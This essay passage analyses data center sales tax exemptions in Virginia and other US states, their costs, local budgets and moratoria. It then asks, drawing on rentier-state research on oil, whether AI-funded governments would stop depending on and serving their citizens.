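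Construction brings in more because as many as 1,500 people work on the site at the peak, but it lasts only 12 to 18 months.

Virginia's counties tax a data center's equipment, land and building. JLARC calculates that they would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from the same $150 million of equipment, depending on their tax rates. A county at the top of that range gives up $1.5 million in local sales tax and collects $10.8 million in property tax on the equipment.

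The county taxes a data center's machines, and it even benefits from the small workforce, because 50 employees add little traffic to its roads and few children to its schools. The state of Virginia depends heavily on taxing what people earn and buy, so a building full of machines brings it little revenue.

### What the exemption costs

Operators reported saving $929 million in sales tax in fiscal year 2023. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) lists reported savings of $1.94 billion for fiscal 2025. Operators also reported 1,610 new permanent jobs in 2025, which is about $1.2 million in lost tax per new job. This comparison is unfair to the exemption because it omits construction workers, suppliers and existing data center employees.

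JLARC's auditors published a fuller estimate in November 2026. The exemption cost an average of $811.5 million a year between fiscal 2021 and 2025, and the business it attracted generated $179.4 million a year in state taxes, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). The state got back 22 cents for every dollar it gave up. The exemption supported 29 jobs for each $1 million of lost tax, Scott (2026) reports in *JLARC*, which works out to about $34,500 per job.

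Two years earlier, JLARC had estimated the return at 48 cents and 84 jobs. Operators have had to report all their exempt purchases only since 2022, so earlier estimates probably missed much of the spending on replacement servers, which may explain part of the difference.

| Estimate | Taxes counted as a return | Return per $1 of exemption |
|---|---|---|
| JLARC, 2024 | State | $0.48 |
| JLARC, November 2026 | State | $0.22 |
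| Virginia Department of Taxation, January 2026 | State | $0.53 |
| Virginia Department of Taxation, January 2026 | State and local | $1.65 |

The department's estimates are higher partly because it credits the exemption with jobs that already existed, reasoning that operators might otherwise have closed their data centers instead of buying new servers. The largest difference comes from local taxes, which make up $3.63 billion of the $5.35 billion that the department expects over five years.

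Supporters of the exemption also point to wages. Cardinal News (2026), using JLARC's earlier figures, noted that each dollar of the exemption produced $6.10 of labor income, while most other incentives produced no more than $2.10. But the state would have to collect more than 16 percent of that $6.10 in tax to recover the dollar.

All these estimates depend on how much data center investment would have come to Virginia without the exemption. The department uses a JLARC estimate that 90 percent would have gone elsewhere. On that assumption, the exemption leaves Virginia and its local governments $1.25 billion better off over five years. The gain disappears if only about 75 percent would have gone elsewhere.

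Nobody can observe that percentage. Operators told JLARC that the exemption was a key consideration, but they have an interest in saying so. California and northern New Jersey, which have no exemption, have relatively few data centers for their populations. But Northern Virginia also has a dense fiber network, a skilled workforce and the federal government as a customer, all of which would remain if the exemption ended.

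### Loudoun County's budget

About half of Virginia's data center industry is in Loudoun County, outside Washington, DC. According to JLARC, the county collected $733 million from data centers in fiscal 2023, or 31 percent of its local tax revenue, compared with 7 percent in neighboring Prince William County. Tucker (2026) reports in *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* that data centers supplied 40 percent of Loudoun's tax revenue by August 2026. A county development official told Tucker that data centers were "the reason we were building schools and keeping taxes low".

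Loudoun County taxes data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value and homes at $0.805. It kept the same home rate for 2026, although the average homeowner's bill was still due to rise by about $141 because home values had risen, Blue Ridge Leader reports. The county also cut its tax rate on cars. Nearby Arlington County raised its home rate to $1.053, according to its *FY 2027 Adopted Budget* (2026). On a $700,000 home, the difference is about $1,700 a year, though data centers are not the only difference between the counties.

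Prince William has shifted taxes from households to computer equipment more directly. In 2025 its supervisors planned to raise the tax on computer equipment from $3.70 to $4.15 per $100, expecting it to bring in $18 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). The same budget lowered the tax rate on homes from $0.92 to $0.906. A year later the county cut that rate again, to $0.865, reducing the average household's bill by $56, according to Prince William County's *Board of County Supervisors Adopts FY2027 Budget and Reduces Real Estate Tax*.

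The effect can be larger in a small place. In East Wenatchee, a town in Washington State with a cluster of data centers, the property tax rate on one parcel fell from $9.82 per $1,000 in 2023 to $7.82 in 2025. The Washington State Department of Revenue (2025) attributes the fall to the value that data centers added to the tax rolls. The lower rate would save the owner of a $400,000 home $800 a year.

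Local officials openly want this revenue. A supervisor in Louisa County, Virginia, told Cville Right Now that development there would help "shift the tax burden from the homeowners" to business.

Loudoun now depends on taxing servers much as a national government depends on taxing wages. Equipment loses taxable value quickly, so revenue falls if operators stop replacing it. The county set up a fund in 2023 to protect against such swings, and its proposed budget for fiscal 2026 put $47.7 million into it, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The county is still expanding its services, and its 2027 budget adds 234 staff positions, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026).

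### Competition between governments

Every state that borders Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) finds that Virginia's own exemption loses money for the state, and a simple example shows why so many states offer one anyway.

Suppose a company will build one data center in one of ten equally suitable states. The data center would bring its host 10 in sales tax and 2 in other taxes. If no state offers a sales tax exemption, each has a one-in-ten chance of collecting 12, or 1.2 on average. If only one state offers an exemption, it is sure to get the data center and collects 2, so every state has a reason to offer one. Once all ten do, each has a one-in-ten chance of collecting 2, or 0.2 on average. Together the ten states collect 2 instead of 12, and the company keeps the other 10. If one state then repeals its exemption,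 the company will build elsewhere and that state will collect nothing.

The company builds the same data center in every version of the example. The states would be better off if they all agreed to charge the tax, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement. Counties compete in the same way. Some in Virginia have cut their tax rates on computer equipment so far that they would collect only $0.4 million on the $150 million of equipment in the example.

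AI gives local governments another reason to welcome data centers. If servers in Loudoun run software that replaces an insurance analyst in Ohio, Ohio and the federal government lose the tax on the analyst's salary, while Loudoun collects property tax on the servers. If Loudoun had refused the data center, another county would have taken it, and the analyst would still have lost the job. So even officials who worry about AI's effect on jobs gain by approving the data center. AI training is especially easy to locate elsewhere because, as JLARC notes, the servers don't need to be near the people who use the trained model.

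### States that changed course

A dispute over the exemption nearly left Virginia without a budget in 2026. Louise Lucas, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, led a group that wanted to repeal the exemption, and the legislature ended its regular session without a deal. Opponents of repeal argued that the state had promised the exemption until 2035 and would damage its reputation with business by ending it early (Khalil 2026, *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse*).

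In the final week before the new budget year, Virginia lawmakers kept the exemption and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that data centers use. It is the first statewide tax of its kind in the United States, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). It is close to a compute tax, since servers that do more processing generally use more power.

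JLARC estimated in 2024 that Virginia's data centers used about 5,050 megawatts. If they drew that much around the clock, the new tax would raise roughly $490 million a year, about a quarter of what operators saved in sales tax in fiscal 2025. By December 15, 2026, a committee of legislators is due to recommend further ways to raise money from the industry. JLARC had earlier suggested replacing the full exemption with a partial one, because most of the economic benefit comes during construction, while the exemption costs the state revenue each time operators buy new servers.

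Washington State went further. Lawmakers extended its exemption to the Seattle area in 2022 but ended it for replacement servers from July 1, 2026, as Plautz (2026) reports in *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*. The stated purpose of the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6231* (2026) is to raise revenue "to maintain essential state services". The governor's office expects the change to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end the remaining exemption for new data centers, which would raise more than $25 million a year, according to Robinson (2026) in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*. The legislature has yet to vote on his plan, which would also require operators to pay for the power they use and meet strict water standards.

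Other states have moved at different speeds:

- Minnesota ended its sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity in 2025, according to the Minnesota Legislative Budget Office (2026).
- In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine halted the exemption for new data centers in 2026.
- In Pennsylvania, members of both parties in the state House voted in June 2026 to revoke the exemption, as Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026) reports. Both chambers passed repeal language, but by mid-September it had not reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).
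- In Wisconsin, which stands to lose more than $2 billion according to Kertscher, both main candidates for governor said before the November election that they supported ending the exemption, Focal News' *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026) reports.
- Texas has kept its exemption, which costs more than $1 billion a year and will soon be the most expensive in the country, according to Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*. Auditors had examined only 20 of the 138 data centers that qualify by July 2026 and found six breaking the rules, Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas’ multibillion-dollar sales tax exemption for data centers is growing*.

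The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) disputes that these states are losing money at all. It argues that states almost always exempt equipment that businesses use for production, so exempting servers is ordinary tax treatment and not a subsidy. Many economists oppose robot taxes for the same reason, and it is a fair argument about how a sales tax should work. But it doesn't fit Virginia's exemption, which requires 50 well-paid jobs and $150 million of investment. A state that only wanted to avoid taxing business equipment would have no reason to set those conditions.

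### Electricity bills and local moratoria

Residents have reasons to oppose data centers beyond their effect on a county's budget, such as higher electricity bills. JLARC expects Virginia's demand for power to double within ten years if nothing constrains it, mainly because of data centers. It estimates that building the necessary power plants and lines could, by 2040, add $14 to $37 a month before inflation to the costs of a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity supplier. That is $168 to $444 a year, several times the $56 that the average Prince William household saved from its latest tax cut. Dominion also supplies households in places that have no data centers and so collect no property tax from them.

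JLARC found that most data centers in Virginia use about as much water as a large office building, or less, although a few use far more. Noise from data centers bothers some people who live nearby, even when it complies with local rules.

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers, according to Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*. The pauses are usually temporary:

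| Place | Decision in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Davie County, North Carolina | July | One year |
| Durham County, North Carolina | August | Nine months |
| Linn County, Iowa | By early September | 18 months |
| Pima County, Arizona | September | 120 days |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | September | One year |

Davie County commissioners passed a one-year data center moratorium after residents raised environmental and health concerns (Laissle 2026, *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium*). Pima County passed a 120-day moratorium to give itself time to consider public health and revise its zoning rules (Cree 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). Palm Beach County will use its one-year moratorium to write rules for very large AI data centers (Dorsainvil 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). Durham County's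 nine-month moratorium on large data centers matches one already in force in the city of Durham (Michaels and Chen 2026, *Durham County approves a nine-month moratorium on large data centers*).

Forsyth County, also in North Carolina, rejected a data center moratorium after its attorney warned of lawsuits, as Laissle reports in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns* (2026).

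A county that pauses data center approvals can push developers into neighboring areas. The Linn County, Iowa, supervisor who voted against a freeze on new approvals argued that it would send companies to small towns with fewer staff to negotiate with Google, according to Direct Message News' *Linn County, Iowa just froze all new data center approvals* (2026). Data centers that some places refuse may therefore end up in those with the least bargaining power and the greatest need for new revenue.

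### Building data centers and using AI

The exemptions probably affect where companies build data centers more than how many they build. Repeals could raise the cost of new projects by about 7 percent, according to Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*. If every state ended its exemption, AI companies passed the whole 7 percent on to customers, and the price of AI were halving every year, the price would reach any given level about five weeks later than it otherwise would.

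Electricity limits data center construction more than taxes do. JLARC found that Virginia would struggle to build enough power plants and lines to meet even half of the unconstrained demand. When data centers are already waiting for power, a tax break only changes the order in which they get it. If county moratoria on data centers spread widely, they could slow AI more than repealing the tax breaks would, because a company can pay a 7 percent tax but can't build where the county forbids it.

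Refusing data centers does little to protect local workers from AI. During Davie County's moratorium, an employer there can still buy the same AI services as one in Loudoun, at the same price. Attracting data centers doesn't make local employers adopt AI sooner either. Loudoun's data center revenue depends on the value of the servers within its borders, whoever uses them, so it gives county officials no budget reason to care whether local employers adopt AI.

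Virginia's state government is in a more awkward position because it taxes both the pay of office workers whom AI might replace and the electricity that the servers use. An AI system that replaces a $100,000 employee in Richmond would cost the state $5,000 a year in lost income tax, at the 5 percent rate used earlier. The electricity tax would make up that loss only if the system used about 450,000 kilowatt-hours a year in Virginia.

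## Governments that do not need their citizens' taxes

Loudoun County relies heavily on taxing data centers, and its residents have benefited. A national government funded by AI profits might treat its people equally well. But some researchers think that governments look after people partly because they need to tax them, and that a government with another source of income would gradually lose interest in doing so. Much of their evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

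### The rentier state

A rentier state lives mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than on taxes on its people's work. According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001), Hussein Mahdavy gave the term this meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987) then set out more exact conditions. Rent, meaning income from owning something rather than from working, must dominate the economy, come from abroad, need few people to produce it, and go mainly to the government. The foreign origin matters because rent paid inside a country comes out of someone else's production there, while payments from foreign buyers can support a country that produces little else. The Belfer Center (2026), a research center at Harvard, still defines rents in nearly the same way.

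The Arab oil states of the 1980s fit this description closely. Oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue, but only 2 to 3 percent of their workers produced or distributed it. Their governments handed out much of the money. Kuwait bought land from prominent families at prices far above market value, and most citizens who wanted a government job got one. Iraq still does something similar, employing about 40 percent of its workforce in the public sector at twice the private-sector wage, according to the Belfer Center.

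Beblawi thought that people who paid almost no tax would demand less say in politics. The argument applies in reverse a familiar account of English and French history, in which rulers who wanted more tax had to give their subjects some representation. Ross adds other ways oil might protect a ruler. Oil money can pay for favors, for soldiers and police, and for state bodies that crowd out independent associations. An economy that grows by pumping oil also needs fewer of the educated, specialized workers who tend to press for democracy.

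Some specialists doubt that taxation leads people to demand accountability. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found little evidence that it had ever done so in the Middle East. Harsh taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

### Does oil hinder democracy?

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He asked whether oil exports as a share of GDP helped predict a country's score five years later, after controlling for its earlier score, income, Muslim share of the population, OECD membership, and worldwide trends. A state that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, where oil exports were about 45 percent of GDP, would lose roughly 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Food and other farm exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming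 employs many people and its earnings usually go to private owners.

The estimated damage was much smaller in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds oil worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points if its average income had been $800, but only 0.16 points if its average income had been $8,000.

Ross also found that governments were more democratic if they raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services. But controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, and the effect of taxes faded when he looked two or three years ahead instead of one. If low taxes were the main reason that oil protects autocrats, both results should have been stronger.

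A weakness of comparing countries is that Kuwait differs from Costa Rica in many ways besides oil. Economists often address this with fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that his oil result disappears under this method.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared countries with themselves over time, using data that go back to 1800. In eight of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose, as the resource curse theory predicts. In 19 the two rose together, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a larger group of countries did not find a resource curse either.

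Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a country's history cannot show what would have happened without oil. The oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the other states democratized much more.

Andersen and Ross also argue that most oil-producing governments did not receive much of the oil money before the 1970s, because seven large Western companies controlled the trade and kept most of the profit. Governments then took over the oil fields or renegotiated their contracts, and their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974, according to a study they cite. When Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil change around 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's model, they find a resource curse in the later period. After 1980, countries with little or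 no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score modestly, by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when the later period starts. Andersen and Ross cannot prove that government control of the money caused the change, because the records of nationalization are too poor. They also cite studies in which oil helps autocracies survive but has no average effect on democracies. The evidence that oil money protects autocrats is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies.

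### Countries that shared the income

Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and its government invests the money abroad through a public wealth fund. In early 2025 the fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). The government aims to spend only the expected return, about 3 percent a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. Norwegians also pay high taxes on their wages, so the government has continued to rely on them for revenue. Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and the economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries without these advantages could easily copy its approach.

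Alaska relies heavily on oil revenue. It abolished its state income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. A 1976 constitutional amendment puts at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaskans kept their vote and their courts, though they also live under the US Constitution and pay federal taxes.

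The dividend was less secure than it looked. In 2016, when low oil prices had opened a large hole in the budget, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Without an income tax, the state had to cover the gap from dividends, services or savings. Alaska's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature decides how much to pay, so recipients had no legal claim to the dividend.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a comparison of the two countries by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the oil money, did much worse, with child deaths falling only from 263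 to 109. Irwin and colleagues' paper on token taxes lists Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty, but Oman's health record makes that hard to believe.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which was credible in Oman and led the sultan to build a welfare state to head it off. Oil income lowered the economic return on looking after people in both countries, but only Oman's sultan had a political reason to do so.

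Botswana shows that a poor country can escape the resource curse too. In the 1990s its mineral exports equaled 35 percent of GDP, the highest share on Ross's list, yet it has held regular multiparty elections since independence in 1966. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, treats the success of Botswana and Norway as the central puzzle for research on the curse.

### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine apply the rentier-state argument to AI that can do almost any job. They claim that states and companies invest in people because people produce something worth taxing or selling, and because people can remove leaders from power. If AI does the work, the first reason disappears. A government that taxes AI companies gains no revenue by teaching children to read. Drago and Laine write that parents will still want human teachers, but that nobody with money will have a financial reason to fund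 the schools.

They expect this "intelligence curse" to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so even an autocrat has some reason to prepare the population for other work, but AI does not run out. Oil states also still need people as soldiers, police and clerks, while AI might replace those too. They suggest watching the makeup of public revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets 75 percent of its revenue from oil.

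Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because voters tell them to and partly because governments cannot function without people's taxes, work and military service. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, had autocratic governments that educated their people because the economy required it, and both became democracies about two generations later. If governments came to depend on AI systems for revenue, security and administration, they would lose these practical reasons to serve people, even if no politician intended to harm anyone.

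Kulveit and colleagues do not expect higher public spending to solve the problem. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone else, people lose their economic influence over the government while the government gains influence over them.

Drago and Laine doubt that AI would make everyone rich enough not to worry. They agree that abundance would reduce the harm, but they note that recent wealth has not ended rivalry between states. Besides oil, they cite the history of bronze and iron. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate a battlefield. Cheaper iron let rulers arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. Examples like this support the idea that technology shapes politics over centuries, but they are much weaker evidence of how quickly a modern democracy would change after its tax base did.

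### Is AI income like oil income?

AI only partly meets Beblawi's conditions for a rentier state. As in the oil industry, a few companies with few employees might earn most of the profit, unless competition drove prices down. But American AI companies earn much of their income from customers at home, who can pay only if they produce or own something. In countries that import AI, the profit flows abroad, so their governments are more likely to run short of money than to grow rich on rents.

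The biggest difference from the oil states is who receives the income. By 1974, oil states took 98 percent of oil profits. The effective federal tax on American corporate profits is about 14.5 percent, and *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi 2025) uses that figure for the share of AI profits the public would get today. Under present law, AI companies would resemble the oil companies of the 1950s, which kept most of the rent. Andersen and Ross found no resource curse in that period. Even so, companies with so much money could buy political influence, and a government that relied on a handful of them for revenue would find them hard to regulate.

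The share of revenue that comes from workers would also fall more slowly than the argument suggests. The table uses the same hypothetical economy, with an output of 100 and tax rates of 40 percent on labor income and 20 percent on capital income. In the last two columns, the government raises the capital tax rate enough to keep total revenue at 32.

| Labor share, % | Revenue with capital tax at 20% | Part of revenue from labor, % | Capital tax needed to collect 32, % | Part of revenue from labor, % |
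|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 75 | 20 | 75 |
| 45 | 29 | 62 | 25 | 56 |
| 30 | 26 | 46 | 29 | 38 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 | 31 | 13 |

In the most extreme US scenario by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, the labor share falls to 45 percent by 2030, and the US government would still get more than half of its revenue from workers. It would depend on capital income as heavily as Saudi Arabia depends on oil only if the labor share fell to between 14 and 20 percent. Even then, much of the capital income would come from houses, pension funds and ordinary companies rather than from a few AI firms.

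Kulveit and colleagues describe a dilemma in which taxing AI income protects the budget but makes the government less dependent on its people. In the table, when the labor share falls to 45 percent, labor's part of revenue drops from 75 to 62 percent without any change in tax policy, because wages have shrunk. The higher capital tax lowers it further, to 56 percent. A government that refused to tax AI profits in order to keep needing its workers would preserve little of that need and would give up revenue worth 3 percent of output every year. To stay as dependent on workers as before, it would have to slow their replacement.

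### Does the vote survive?

Governments already spend heavily on people who pay little in labor taxes. American retirees pay far less than workers do, yet Treasury Secretary Bessent has ruled out cutting their benefits, and President Macron made concessions to many French pensioners after the yellow-vest protests. Pensioners can defend their interests because they vote in large numbers.

Oil seems to have done little harm to established democracies. Ross saw no sign that it had made Norway, Britain or the United States less democratic. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after finding oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. A country that enters the AI era with fair elections and independent courts would probably keep them longer than one that tries to build them later.

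But this evidence is limited because all these democracies still needed human workers and officials. A Norwegian prime minister who wanted to ignore an election would need soldiers to obey, and soldiers can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could do much of the work of police forces, armies and intelligence services. It could also detect protests before they grew. Drago and Laine make the same objection to the Omani example, since a ruler who can spot and stop a revolt early has less reason to buy loyalty with hospitals.

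Elections could also continue but matter less. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Voters could still replace these politicians, but their successors would rely on similar advice. Evidence from oil states cannot test this possibility. Protecting human control over the police, the army and the drafting of laws may therefore matter more for democracy than preserving any particular tax.

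### Would consumption taxes keep the link?

Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should rely on consumption taxes once wages become a small part of national income. Everyone who shops would pay these taxes, but whether that would keep governments interested in their people depends on where shoppers get their money.

Suppose the government pays someone $20,000 a year and charges a 25 percent consumption tax. The person buys goods worth $16,000 before tax and pays $4,000 back. The government could have paid $16,000 and charged no tax, with the same result for both sides, so it gains no net revenue from this person. Someone who lives on wages or on income from shares does add to the government's revenue by spending. A consumption tax therefore keeps the government dependent for revenue only on people who have an income of their own.

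Ross's results don't show whether a consumption tax gives people as much political influence as an income tax, because he counted both in the same measure. Taxing people may give them a reason to demand a voice, but it does not ensure that the government will grant them one. Saudi Arabia introduced VAT in 2018 and tripled the rate to 15 percent in 2020 without giving its people an elected parliament. The Baker Institute's *Subsidy Reform and Tax Increases in the Rentier Middle East* reports that several governments in the region raised taxes or cut subsidies in that period, and that most of them responded to protests about prices with more repression.

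### Public funds and public stakes

Some proposals, including those by Sanders and Altman, would give people a claim on AI profits through ownership. Public ownership can raise money that taxes would not. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a corporate tax rate of only 9 percent, but Abu Dhabi has several large state investors. Nayebi explains that Singapore's government can spend up to half of the expected long-run return on its reserves.

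Nayebi uses a growth model to ask when AI could pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP, or about $12,000 a year for each American adult. The answer depends on *Θ*, the share of AI profits that the public captures through taxes or ownership. If other conditions stay the same, the AI productivity needed on automated tasks is proportional to

*Θ*^(−0.66)

At today's public share of about 14.5 percent, AI would have to become about 5.6 times as productive on those tasks as existing automation. If the public captured a third, the requirement would fall to 3.2 times. By the same formula, full public ownership would lower it only to about 1.6 times, and Nayebi warns that higher running costs could cancel some of that gain. Most of the reduction therefore comes from raising the public share to a third, which would not require a government to nationalize AI companies.

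These numbers are less certain than they look because they depend on the assumptions that 60 percent of AI revenue goes on running costs and that AI creates no new kinds of work for people. In the model, a few dominant companies would also earn more profit for the public to share than many competing ones, so a government that relied on those profits would have a reason to protect the companies from competition.

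If a fund pays out only its returns and earns 3 percent a year, it needs assets worth about 3.7 times GDP to make payments worth 11 percent of GDP. Norway's fund is roughly that size relative to its economy, but Norway has about 5.6 million people and sold its oil to the rest of the world. In a country as large as the United States, a fund on that scale would have to own a large part of the country's companies and property.

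State ownership also does not resolve the dilemma. The government would still decide how much to pay people, as Alaska's did in 2016, and it would gain whenever the companies in its fund replaced workers. Governance rules can reduce this risk. Norway's parliament debates the fund in public, and the fund invests abroad, so the government has no stake in whether Norwegian firms automate.

Drago and Laine would rather give ordinary people direct control over AI and develop tools that make human workers more valuable. Giving each person shares in their own name could combine this with ownership. People would then have an income that didn't depend on next year's budget, and the government would need to tax that income, so it would depend partly on its citizens again. But people can sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens privatization vouchers in 1992, many sold them cheaply, and a small group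 of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this but make the shares worth less to anyone who needed money at once.

Any of these plans would work best if a government began before it needed the income. Norway found its large oil fields in 1969 and made the first deposit in its fund in 1996, when the state already controlled much of the oil revenue. AI companies are privately owned, and their shares are already expensive. To own a large part of them, a government would have to take the shares by law, as Sanders proposes, or buy them with borrowed money or with taxes that still come mostly from wages.
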